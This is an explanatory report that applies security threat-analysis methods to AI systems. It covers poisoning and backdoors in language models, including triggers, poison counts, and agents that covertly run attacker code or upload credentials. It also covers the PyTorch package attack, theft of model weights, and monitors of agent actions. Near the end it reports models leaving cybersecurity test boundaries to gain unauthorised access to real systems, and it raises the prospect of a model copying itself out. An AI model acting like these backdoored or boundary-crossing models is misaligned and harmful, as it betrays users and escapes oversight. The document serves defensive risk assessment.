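The choice between STRIDE variants seems to matter less than one might expect. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared analysts who examined a diagram element by element with analysts who examined each interaction between elements. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024) reports that the second group did better, but that the difference in productivity and precision wasn't statistically significant.

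*Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, compared a team using STRIDE with one using eSTRIDE, a variant that steers analysts towards fewer threats. The STRIDE team listed 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. The study found no incorrect threats in either list, so both teams had a precision of 100 per cent. But that calculation excluded 15 of the STRIDE team's threats because the team hadn't identified an attack scenario or a weakness. Counting them as failures would reduce the team's precision to 44 per cent. These 15 entries named a threat without explaining how it could happen, which is the same problem STRIDE's categories have with extraction and poisoning.

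Each method had one team, so the difference could be due to the people. *Finding security threats that matter*, the extended study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, added a second industrial case. Participants found threats at the same rate with both methods, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. Security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of the results. This is consistent with Shostack's point about special training, because people don't learn how a model reacts to a slightly altered image from general security experience.

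Neither version of STRIDE-AI includes a comparison of several analysts' work on the same system. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz expect their risk scores to vary between assessors and plan a study to measure the variation. Comparing threat lists in the same study would also be useful, since an assessor can't score a threat that isn't listed.

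## Rating the risk of poisoned training data

STRIDE classifies poisoned training data as tampering, but a team still has to rate the risk, which depends on how much text an attacker has to plant. Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. In October 2025, the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that about 250 documents can be enough to create a simple backdoor, regardless of how much clean data is in the training set.

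This makes planting the text look easy. It is harder to rate the chance that the backdoor survives the rest of training and the harm it could do.

### What 250 documents did

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (mostly weights). The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

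Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, while 100 were not enough at any size.

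The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Under the old assumption of 0.1 per cent, the attacker would have needed about 600 times as much text.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the dataset when the researchers planted other behaviours. They made a partly trained model switch from English to German after a trigger. They also fine-tuned a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, (trained it further on a smaller, selected dataset) to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

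Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. They put the documents into the data themselves and did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Anthropic adds in its account of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as bypassing safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns against concluding that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data.

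When the researchers trained the poisoned model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. But this training targeted the exact behaviour they had planted, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't prepare such examples.

### Whether a harmful backdoor survives

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1 per cent of the data for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then put each model through three stages of clean training to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor makes the agent download and run an attacker's program when a request mentions a file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths can occur naturally on that company's machines, so no one has to plant the trigger.

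After all the clean training, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 per cent of requests containing the trigger. In a single attempt, it did so about half the time. The 32-attempt figure was 51.9 per cent for the middle model and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The backdoor was much less effective when the trigger was a rare string of characters, reaching only 10.5 per cent in the largest model.

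These results required about 500,000 poisoned documents. With 250, the attack failed in all five runs. With 2,500 and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command for 1.4 per cent of requests. The counts aren't directly comparable with those of Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues used documents of roughly 200 tokens instead of 1,680. Their 2,500 documents contained about as much text as the 250 in the earlier study. Hu and colleagues also ran each of these smaller tests only once.

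Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 study as evidence that poisoned behaviour survives later training, but the study didn't show this. Their own experiment is much better evidence, at least for small models and large amounts of poisoned data.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) examines an attacker who fine-tunes a model and then publishes it. The backdoored agents worked normally until the system date reached 2026, after which they uploaded the user's credentials while doing the requested work and never mentioned it in their replies. Across 161 training runs, whether the backdoor worked again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data.

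| Study | Planted behaviour | Too few | Number that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, training from scratch | Gibberish | 100 | 250 |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo | Switching to German | Not a fixed limit | 50 to 90 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, fine-tuning | Uploading credentials | Fewer than 750 | Often about 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues, training from scratch, then clean training | Running an attacker's program | 250 | 2,500 (rarely), 500,000 (usually) |

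A team therefore shouldn't use 250 as a general threshold. The number depends on the behaviour, the training stage, the length of the documents and how the attacker writes them. Hu and colleagues got 92.7 per cent with documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, but only 3.2 per cent with sample conversations that demonstrated it.

This may help explain a conflicting result. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned training data with questions and answers that favoured one company over a competitor. The poison raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. A 65-million-parameter model kept 7.4 of 18.6 points. The effect faded more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoor grew stronger. A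 general preference may also be easier to overwrite than a behaviour that clean training never triggers.

### An item that begins on other people's websites

Suppose a company trains a base model on text from the open web and publishes it for others to adapt. If the item in its TARA begins with the downloaded data, the attacker poisons the data before it enters the item. If the item includes the websites, it contains millions of systems that the company can't inspect, and ISO/SAE 21434 excludes external systems anyway. Adding one server to the item was enough for the stolen signing key, but the web is too large to add.

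The company can draw the boundary at its crawler, the program that collects web pages. The item then contains the crawler, the filters, the stored data, the training machines and the weights. The websites stay outside, and the team writes down the assumption that any of them may be hostile. The team can then ask how much hostile text enters the item.

Graf and colleagues estimated this for comments posted under web pages. They multiplied the share of pages with a comment section, the share of comments that remain when software extracts the text, and the share of those pages that pass the filters:

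p = 0.034 · 0.719 · 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

To get n poisoned pages into the data, an attacker must try about n / p pages. For 250 poisoned pages, that is about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have a comment section. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

The estimate is based on comments simulated in stored copies of web pages, so it may not account for spam protection on the live sites. It also uses the filters of one openly documented model, and commercial developers may filter differently. The comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poisoned text than the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

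The asset is also hard to define. A collection of web pages has no correct version to check its integrity against, and a website may allow anyone to comment. It makes more sense to treat the model's behaviour as the asset. The threat scenario is then that text from outside compromises the integrity of that behaviour by linking a harmful action to a trigger.

### Writing the damage scenario too early

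The company has to describe the harm before it knows who will use the model and for what. A base model could end up in a chatbot or in software that controls servers, whereas a car headlamp's function is already fixed when the team writes the damage scenario. The impact ratings below are illustrative and assume the company has added categories for harm to its customers.

| Planted behaviour | Use of the model | Impact |
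|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Chatbot for general questions | Negligible |
| Gibberish after a trigger | Sorting calls to an emergency service | Severe |
| Running an attacker's program | Chatbot that can only write text | Negligible |
| Running an attacker's program | Agent that manages a company's servers | Severe |

Out-of-context development, the standard's approach for suppliers who don't know where their component will be used, fits this problem fairly well. The developer can rate the impact as negligible on the written assumption that no customer lets the model act without an independent check. A customer who builds a server agent would see that the assumption doesn't hold and have to rate the impact again. But anyone can download a published model without reading its assumptions, so a developer who publishes the weights should use the severe rating.

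The damage scenario also affects feasibility, which a TARA normally rates separately. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how random poison reduces a model's general quality. Their results roughly follow

Δ = C · ε^a

Here Δ is the relative increase in perplexity on clean text and ε is the poisoned share of the data. C and a are positive numbers that depend on the model's size and how long it trains. If C, a and the amount of poisoned data stay fixed while the clean data grows tenfold, ε falls to about a tenth and Δ shrinks by a factor of about 10^a. More clean data therefore protects against general quality loss, but it gave little or no protection in the experiments on backdoors. The team has to know which harm it is rating before it can estimate how much text the attacker needs.

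### Easy to plant, uncertain to work

The illustrative ratings below cover three attacks on the same base model. In the first column, the attacker plants 250 documents through web comments, and the team assumes the backdoor works. In the second, the attacker must also develop a harmful backdoor that needs only 250 documents and survives later training, which nobody has yet demonstrated. In the third, the attacker copies Hu and colleagues' published design and needs 500,000 documents.

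| Factor | Plant 250 documents | Develop a backdoor that survives | Copy the published design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one month: 4 | Up to six months: 17 | Over six months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Proficient: 3 | Multiple experts: 8 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Difficult: 10 |
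| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Specialised (rented accelerators): 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 8, high | 30, very low | 32, very low |
| Risk value, severe impact | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The third rating is for an attacker who uses comments, which would mean trying nearly 400 million pages. But Graf and colleagues mention earlier research in which attackers could buy expired web addresses still listed in published datasets. An attacker who controls a whole website can fill it with text. Anthropic similarly notes that an attacker who is sure of getting one page into the data can make that page longer. If this approach took up to a month (4 points), with moderate access (4) and proficient skill (3), the sum would be 11 and the risk value 5, provided that no filter catches the hundreds of thousands of similar documents.

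The attack-potential table measures effort but has no factor for the chance that the attack fails. This hardly mattered for the voltage attack on Tesla's Hardware 4, because the attacker could try again many times a second. But someone who poisons web data gets one attempt each time a company trains a model, and may wait months to find out whether it worked.

A backdoor's success also depends partly on chance. Hu and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model three times with the same amount of poison, and the backdoor's success ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, success ranged from 23 to 99.7 per cent across four runs. The training error was almost identical in all four, so a developer who watched only that would have no warning of a strong backdoor.

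A team can sensibly rate the planting of a backdoor as highly feasible and record the backdoor's survival as a separate claim. Breier and Hou give a chip no credit for resistance without evidence, and the team can likewise give later training no credit for removing a backdoor without evidence. To get that evidence, the developer could plant a harmless backdoor in a trial model, apply its usual later training, and measure how much of the backdoor remains. A small trial model would be cheaper, but the results on model size conflict, so the outcome may not apply to a large one.

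### A valid signature on a poisoned model

A developer can calculate a checksum of the training data, sign the training code and the finished weights, and record which data and code produced which model. A customer can then confirm that nobody has replaced or altered the weights since training. A model trained on poisoned web pages would still pass every check, because the poison was already in the data when the developer calculated the checksum.

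Signed firmware has a similar limitation, but engineers can read its source code and compare it with what the device should do. To work out what the correct weights would have been, they would have to train another model on clean data, which requires knowing which data is clean.

Ordinary tests don't fill this gap. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, and the clean model of the same size averaged 58.3 per cent. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 benchmarks and found nothing that distinguished their poisoned models from clean ones fine-tuned in the same way. In their scenario, the attacker also publishes the model, so even a valid signature would only confirm that the model came from the attacker.

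### Models built on a poisoned model

Many companies fine-tune a published base model instead of training their own. They usually can't inspect the base model's training data, and fine-tuning it on clean data may leave a backdoor in place, as it did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A fault in one base model can therefore reach products whose developers handled their own data correctly.

Models adapted from a poisoned base model do not all retain the fault to the same degree. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a backdoor planted at the start almost disappeared after enough clean training. A company that adapts a base model therefore has to test its own version, because it cannot infer the result from poisoning in the base model or from a clean test of another adapted version.

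Compressing a model can also change its behaviour. Companies often store weights with fewer bits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes research in which this conversion is the trigger. A test of the original model could therefore miss behaviour that appears only in the compressed copy.

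The standard's impact scale doesn't measure how many products inherit a fault, which was also a problem in rating the stolen signing key. Breier and Hou's evidence levels account for this better, because they depend partly on whether a result extends to other units. Applied to a base model, they would require testing for backdoors at the developer and again at each company that changes the model. Finding a backdoor would not undo the damage, because a developer can't recall copies of published weights.

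### A malicious package in PyTorch's supply chain

Attackers have already compromised software that developers use to train models. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a fake package called torchtriton to the public index from which Python programmers install software. The test version of PyTorch, a widely used program for building and training models, depended on a genuine package of the same name from PyTorch's own index. The installation tool gave the public index priority by default, so it could install the fake package instead. According to Smith and Ingram, the fake package sent the attackers user names, network addresses, settings and files from users' home directories.

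Smith and Ingram don't report that it altered any model. But it collected environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and access keys. An attacker with the right keys could change a company's training data or code, so a TARA should treat the theft as a possible first step towards sabotage.

A company that included only its own code and machines in its item would have left out this package, as well as the websites. PyTorch's developers couldn't know what harm the package might do, because they didn't know what their users were training. One bad package could reach everyone who installed it, much as a poisoned base model reaches the models built from it. Uploading such a package might take a proficient attacker (3 points) up to a week (1), with easy access (1), public knowledge and standard equipment. The illustrative sum is 5, so feasibility is high.

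Provenance checks would have worked better here than against poisoned text, because a company could have compared the download's checksum with the genuine package's and rejected the fake. If the company had only recorded the checksum of whatever it first installed, the fake would have passed every later check.

Even an official checksum is only as reliable as the process that creates the release. Smith and Ingram describe mistakes in the release process of TensorFlow, another widely used framework, that could have let an attacker publish malicious official versions with matching checksums.

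### Records, lists and filters

A provenance record lists where each document came from, when the crawler collected it, and which models were trained on it. Once somebody finds a harmful document, the developer can use the record to look for other documents from the same source and identify every affected model. The record doesn't show whether a document is harmful. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates, marking pages with new comments as riskier, and giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. A developer could leave out all comments, but this would remove useful text and wouldn't stop attackers who control whole websites.

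A list of components does the same for software and models. It includes the base model, the datasets, the software libraries and their versions, and any later changes to the weights. After the torchtriton attack, a company could have used such a list to check whether it had installed the fake package. The list must also include the models from which the base model was derived if it is to help with inherited faults. It depends on honest suppliers, because a publisher who plants a backdoor can leave the poisoned dataset off the list.

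Filtering tries to remove the poison before training. Suppose N poisoned documents reach a filter that catches a share r of them. The number left is

N · (1 − r)

If 10,000 poisoned documents reach the filter, it has to catch 99 per cent of them to leave only 100, which was too few for the attack to work in Souly and colleagues' experiment. If the attacker doubles the number of documents, the filter must halve the share it misses. A developer can make the filter strict, because losing one clean document in a thousand usually does little harm.

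The filters that Graf and colleagues tested screen for poor writing and the wrong language, and they treated pages with planted comments much like pages with ordinary ones. Using a model to rewrite web text before training, as some developers do, removed the planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. Hu and colleagues' documents would be even harder to catch because they look like ordinary technical notes. A filter that stops the 2025 attack may therefore do little against the 2026 one.

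### A fresh TARA at each training stage

A team that does a single TARA before training has to guess at facts that become available later. Repeating the TARA at each stage lets the team replace those guesses.

| Stage | New information | What to rate again |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Sources and filters | How easily an attacker can plant text |
| Training the base model | Software and people involved | Whether someone could alter data or code inside the company |
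| Fine-tuning | Smaller datasets and their suppliers | Whether dozens or hundreds of bad examples could get in |
| Compressing and publishing | Final weights and likely users | Whether a backdoor remains or appears in the final version |
| Putting the model to use | Tools and permissions | Impact of a harmful action |

This is the most useful of the remedies for the rating itself, because it corrects the impact once the use is known and the feasibility once the data is known. But each company that takes over the work needs the previous company's assumptions and test results. As with Rowhammer, the publication of a more effective attack is also a reason to reopen the rating. A rating from early 2025 that assumed an attacker needed 0.1 per cent of the data should have changed that October.

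When the model is in use, the company can check its actions without knowing whether it contains a backdoor. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's permissions and checking commands before they run. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor in which a small model screens every action and a larger one reviews the suspicious ones in context. It caught every malicious upload in their test and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate actions, or about 17 false alarms a day for an agent that takes 1,000 legitimate actions daily. The test contained only one kind of malicious command, so the result doesn't show how well the monitor would detect others.

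## Protecting frontier model weights by attacker capability

Stealing a model gives someone else a copy, which they can run without the owner's restrictions. Unlike data poisoning, theft leaves the original model unchanged. A TARA would rate each attack path to this theft separately. The main published guidance on frontier models, the most capable models of their time, instead starts with an attacker and sets out what a company needs to stop them.

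*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by attacker capability, and a task force has since drafted a standard for the highest one. The levels deal with attacks by states better than a TARA does, but they give chip and server makers little guidance on what their products have to do.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND considers only the copying of weights, not tampering with them. It sorts attackers into five categories by skill and resources and defines a security level (SL) for each.

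| Level | Operations it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Encrypted weights, a second factor at login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, penetration tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | No direct reading of the weights, two independent layers of defence |
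| SL4 | Standard operations by intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special hardware modules, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A layer counts as independent if the company believes it would hold even if every other layer failed. At SL3, RAND would let no more than 20 people copy the weights, and it expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of all staff, whichever is more. At SL4, it expects a team of about 100.

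RAND offers these lists for orientation, not as a compliance standard, and doesn't say which level a given model needs. Developers decide that in policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which tie safety requirements to a model's capabilities. When RAND wrote, such policies often named the attackers a company should be able to stop but contained no concrete plans for stopping them. RAND thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and the task force is working towards 2028 or 2029, so a developer who claimed SL5 today would need very strong evidence.

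### How RAND made its estimates

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, by which it means techniques such as guessing passwords or bribing an employee. Annex G of the car standard uses the term only for the place from which an attacker works. RAND included most of these techniques because it found a real attack that used them. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented expected them soon, or because several experts knew of cases that had never become public.

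RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. They scored how feasible each technique is for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 security. A technique counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if they need other techniques to finish the theft. The score also reflects whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

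The experts then commented on draft scores and discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the techniques, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion, not mathematical averages.

RAND assigns each measure against a technique to the lowest security level whose attacker scored above 1 for that technique. Eight techniques scored 1 for the three weaker attacker categories and more than 1 for at least one of the two strongest, so a company that aims for SL3 can leave out measures against them. RAND also adjusted the lists after consulting the experts, so the scores alone don't determine which measures appear at each level.

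The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about strong ones. They differed widely on side channels and on how easily states can draw on large stocks of zero-days (flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about). Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. The lists for SL1 and SL2 therefore have broad support, but those for SL4 and SL5 are closer to informed guesses.

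Because a score covers a single operation, it understates the danger from an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

An attacker with a 10 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. RAND estimates that the leading states can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year across all their targets.

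### What a TARA makes of a state attacker

An attack that scores the maximum of 57 points in the attack-potential table has very low feasibility, so even a severe impact gives it a risk value of only 2, which most organisations would accept.

The attackers that SL5 should stop can carry out such an attack, even though it requires the highest level on all five factors. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge spending years on the task, with a budget of up to $1 billion. The "very low" rating is reasonable for attackers in general, since hardly anyone has these means, but it is misleading for an asset that interests the few who do.

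RAND adds that the cost of developing an attack is a poor guide to what states can do, because they reuse the tools they build and attacking one more target costs them little. An analyst could allow for this by reducing the elapsed time from over six months to a week. But the sum would only fall from 57 to 39, and the attack feasibility rating would still be very low.

The two approaches also differ in scope. A TARA of an accelerator or a server covers that product and is unlikely to include extorting an employee or an armed break-in, both of which are on RAND's list. RAND stresses that money spent against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. An OR node in an attack tree expresses the same idea, but RAND considers a much wider range of attacks.

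### A theft that nobody can undo

The owner of a stolen model can't undo the theft without finding and deleting every copy. By contrast, a carmaker can recall cars with a weak gateway, and a cloud provider can replace altered weights with a clean copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The owner can therefore do little to reduce the harm after a theft.

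The theft also leaves the original weights in place. The service keeps running and gives the same answers, so neither an outage monitor nor a checksum of the weights detects the theft. The owner may notice the copying while it is under way, but RAND points out that the most advanced intruders usually stay undetected for years.

The harm from stolen weights depends on what the thief does with them, which the owner can't know when writing the damage scenario. The thief could run a competing chatbot, or remove the model's safety training and use it to attack hospitals. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Using a finished model is cheap by comparison, at less than half a cent per thousand tokens on RAND's figures.

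The developer could rate both outcomes in a TARA. The competing chatbot might cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a severe financial impact. The attacks on hospitals might kill people, which is a severe safety impact. If feasibility is medium, both get a risk value of 4. The scale has no level above severe, so the risk value doesn't distinguish a commercial loss from a danger to the public.

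The two harms also develop differently over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued and the price of computing power stayed the same, a competitor could match a $78 million model for about $10 million after two years. The thief's head start therefore shrinks, but the stolen copy remains as capable as it was when taken.

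A company can address part of this by adding an impact category for danger to the public and reporting it separately, as a carmaker might do for business harm. The category's levels could depend on how many people a misused model might injure and what else the thief would need. The company could then use the result to choose a security level, a choice that RAND's method leaves open.

### How long a model takes to leave

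Since nobody can undo the theft, it makes sense to slow it down. If a copy occupies S gigabytes and R gigabytes a year can leave the building, copying takes

t = S / R

RAND gives example limits for R. At SL3, researchers may run their own code on the weights if the output stays below 1 per cent of the weights' size a year. At SL4, all network connections together may carry up to 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, and hardware such as a low-bandwidth cable enforces the limit. At SL5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave a completely isolated network.

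A model with 500 billion 16-bit weights occupies 1,000 gigabytes, but a thief may not need all of it. RAND notes that models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, which would reduce the copy to 250 gigabytes. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities.

| Rate | Full copy, 1,000 GB | 4-bit copy, 250 GB | Quarter of the 4-bit copy, 62.5 GB |
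|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second (no limit) | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 50 GB a month | 20 months | 5 months | 5 weeks |
| 50 GB a year (5 per cent) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 10 GB a year (1 per cent) | 100 years | 25 years | 6 years |

RAND therefore recommends treating a model as if it were at most a tenth of its actual size. In this example, that would make the SL4 limit 5 gigabytes a year, and exfiltrating the smallest copy would take over 12 years.

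Two of RAND's numbers are hard to reconcile with its other limits. For this model, the 50 gigabytes a month allowed at SL5 is 12 times the SL4 limit. The SL4 limit still applies to network connections at SL5, and several people must approve everything that leaves the isolated network, so the larger allowance depends on their vigilance. At SL3, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher and a cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 60 times what the 1 per cent limit allows.

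It is hard to run a public service under such a limit. A service that produced a billion tokens a day, at about four bytes of text each, would send out 4 gigabytes a day, or nearly 1,500 a year, about 29 times the SL4 limit. The company could spread the work over many sites and give each its own limit. But if 20 sites could each send out 5 per cent of the weights' size a year, an attacker who had compromised them all could assemble a full copy in a year. RAND's experts argued heatedly about these limits, which some thought extremely useful and compatible with legitimate work, and others thought ineffective and very harmful to that work.

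The method works only because weights are large. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply RAND's security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make models better. Someone can reveal these insights in a conversation, so the main way to protect them is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. A company may choose different levels for the two assets, such as SL4 for its weights and the equivalent of SL2 for its insights.

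### A module that never releases the weights

Banks and certificate authorities keep their most important cryptographic keys in hardware security modules, which use a key on request but never release it. RAND proposes a similar module that would hold model weights in a tamper-resistant enclosure, answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning. Its hardware would block any transfer of the weights out of the module, so even someone with full control of the server couldn't read them.

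RAND knew of no such module in 2024, and it listed problems that a designer would have to solve. A large model runs on many accelerators at once, so the modules would have to exchange data quickly. Fine-tuning can also leak the weights, because it reveals how the model's output changes with its input, so the designer has to restrict fine-tuning without making it useless. RAND also wants the enclosure to meet level 6 of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, but that standard has only four levels, so a supplier couldn't prove that it met the requirement.

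The idea of a secure weight module has support. In Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society ranked it eighth in importance among the field's priorities, and confidential computing fourth. The ranking shows what they want but gives little evidence of whether anyone can build it. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security testing, as they disclose, but this matters more for the paper's advice on audits than for its view of hardware.

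### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit group whose technical members include security engineers from frontier AI companies. It wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Version 0.1 of its standard, dated March 2026, covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips. The standard supplements a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency, so that companies already using the catalogue can see what SL5 adds.

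The standard protects "covered models", which are models that pass a capability threshold. Each company sets its own threshold, so two companies could treat equally dangerous models differently. Unlike RAND, Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect the models' integrity and availability, and the research behind them. They have in mind a company whose models carry out most of its AI research. Such a company would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, which makes strict limits on outgoing data easier to accept.

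All work on covered models takes place on a network with no outside connection. Within this network, the weights stay in weight enclaves, each occupying part or all of a single building. Only tested and signed code may run there, and nobody may write or try out code interactively. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. A model inside can design an experiment and send out a short plan for less capable models elsewhere on the network to carry out. The company can also strip a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.

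The accelerators in an enclave have to protect the weights even from the server that contains them:

- Each accelerator decides for itself which parts of its memory the server may read.
- It encrypts the data that it sends to other accelerators.
- It runs only signed code, and it can prove to others what it is running.
- It resists tampering wherever data is unencrypted, including in its computing cores.

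Current products fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell depends on the server's processor, and that commercial designs exclude physical attacks. The forged attestations described earlier show why both matter. Signed code isn't enough either, because an attacker who controls the server might combine several permitted operations into a sequence that leaks data. An accelerator could check the order of operations, or the company could allow only larger blocks of code that it has examined as a whole. Chip makers have to include most of these features before they finish a design, so a company that asks later has to wait for the next generation of chips.

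The building rules come from US requirements for rooms where officials handle classified intelligence. These rooms normally have no windows, and people may not bring in wireless devices. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. The racks that process covered models need 100 decibels of shielding, which reduces the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion. The shielding addresses the kind of emissions that researchers used to recover individual weights from small Nvidia modules.

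Thiergart and colleagues give no financial cost, but they acknowledge the burden on research. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites would have to exchange updates about as large as the weights. For the 1,000-gigabyte model, a single exchange would use 20 years of the SL4 allowance. The standard therefore requires couriers with encrypted storage for large transfers.

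Other gaps are more fundamental. The draft sets no number for the limit on outgoing data. It calls for screening all incoming data for poisoning and other hostile content, although Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet do this reliably against a skilled attacker. They doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, and they don't know whether a company's certification of its own buildings means much. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the missing hardware, software, facilities and staff checks, which would shift part of the work to the state.

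### Attackers with AI assistance

AI models can help attackers find weaknesses and run more attacks at once. In the attack-potential table, this help mainly affects elapsed time and expertise. The illustrative ratings below compare two attacks that both start at 24 points. In the first, an expert with easy access remotely exploits a flaw in the server's software, which takes up to six months. In the second, an expert repair contractor uses the memory probe from the attestation attack, which takes up to a month. We assume that AI cuts the first time to a month and the second to a week, and lets a proficient attacker do an expert's work.

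| Effect of AI assistance | Remote attack through software | Memory probe fitted by a contractor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24, low | 24, low |
| Less time | 11, high | 21, low |
| Less skill | 21, low | 21, low |
| Both | 8, high | 18, medium |

With a severe impact, the risk value rises from 3 to 5 for the remote attack and from 3 to 4 for the probe. AI doesn't give the contractor longer access to the server. Because the time scale is uneven, saving months also lowers the sum far more than needing less skill does. An analyst who wants to use such ratings would need to measure how long real intrusions take with and without AI, and repeat the measurements as models improve.

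RAND's levels go out of date for the same reason. The scores describe what each category of attacker could do in 2024. If AI lets a professional hacker use techniques that previously required a criminal syndicate, the definition of SL2 stays the same but its listed measures are no longer enough. The limits on outgoing data are less affected, because a slow cable limits the transfer rate however skilled the attacker is.

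The model can also be the threat. In 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI went outside the boundaries of cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems, according to Channel Insider's *Open Secure AI Alliance Proposes SAFE Framework for AI Security Incidents*. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself to the outside as a kind of insider. They expect many defences against states to work against such a model too, but their draft contains none designed for it.

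### From a level to a component

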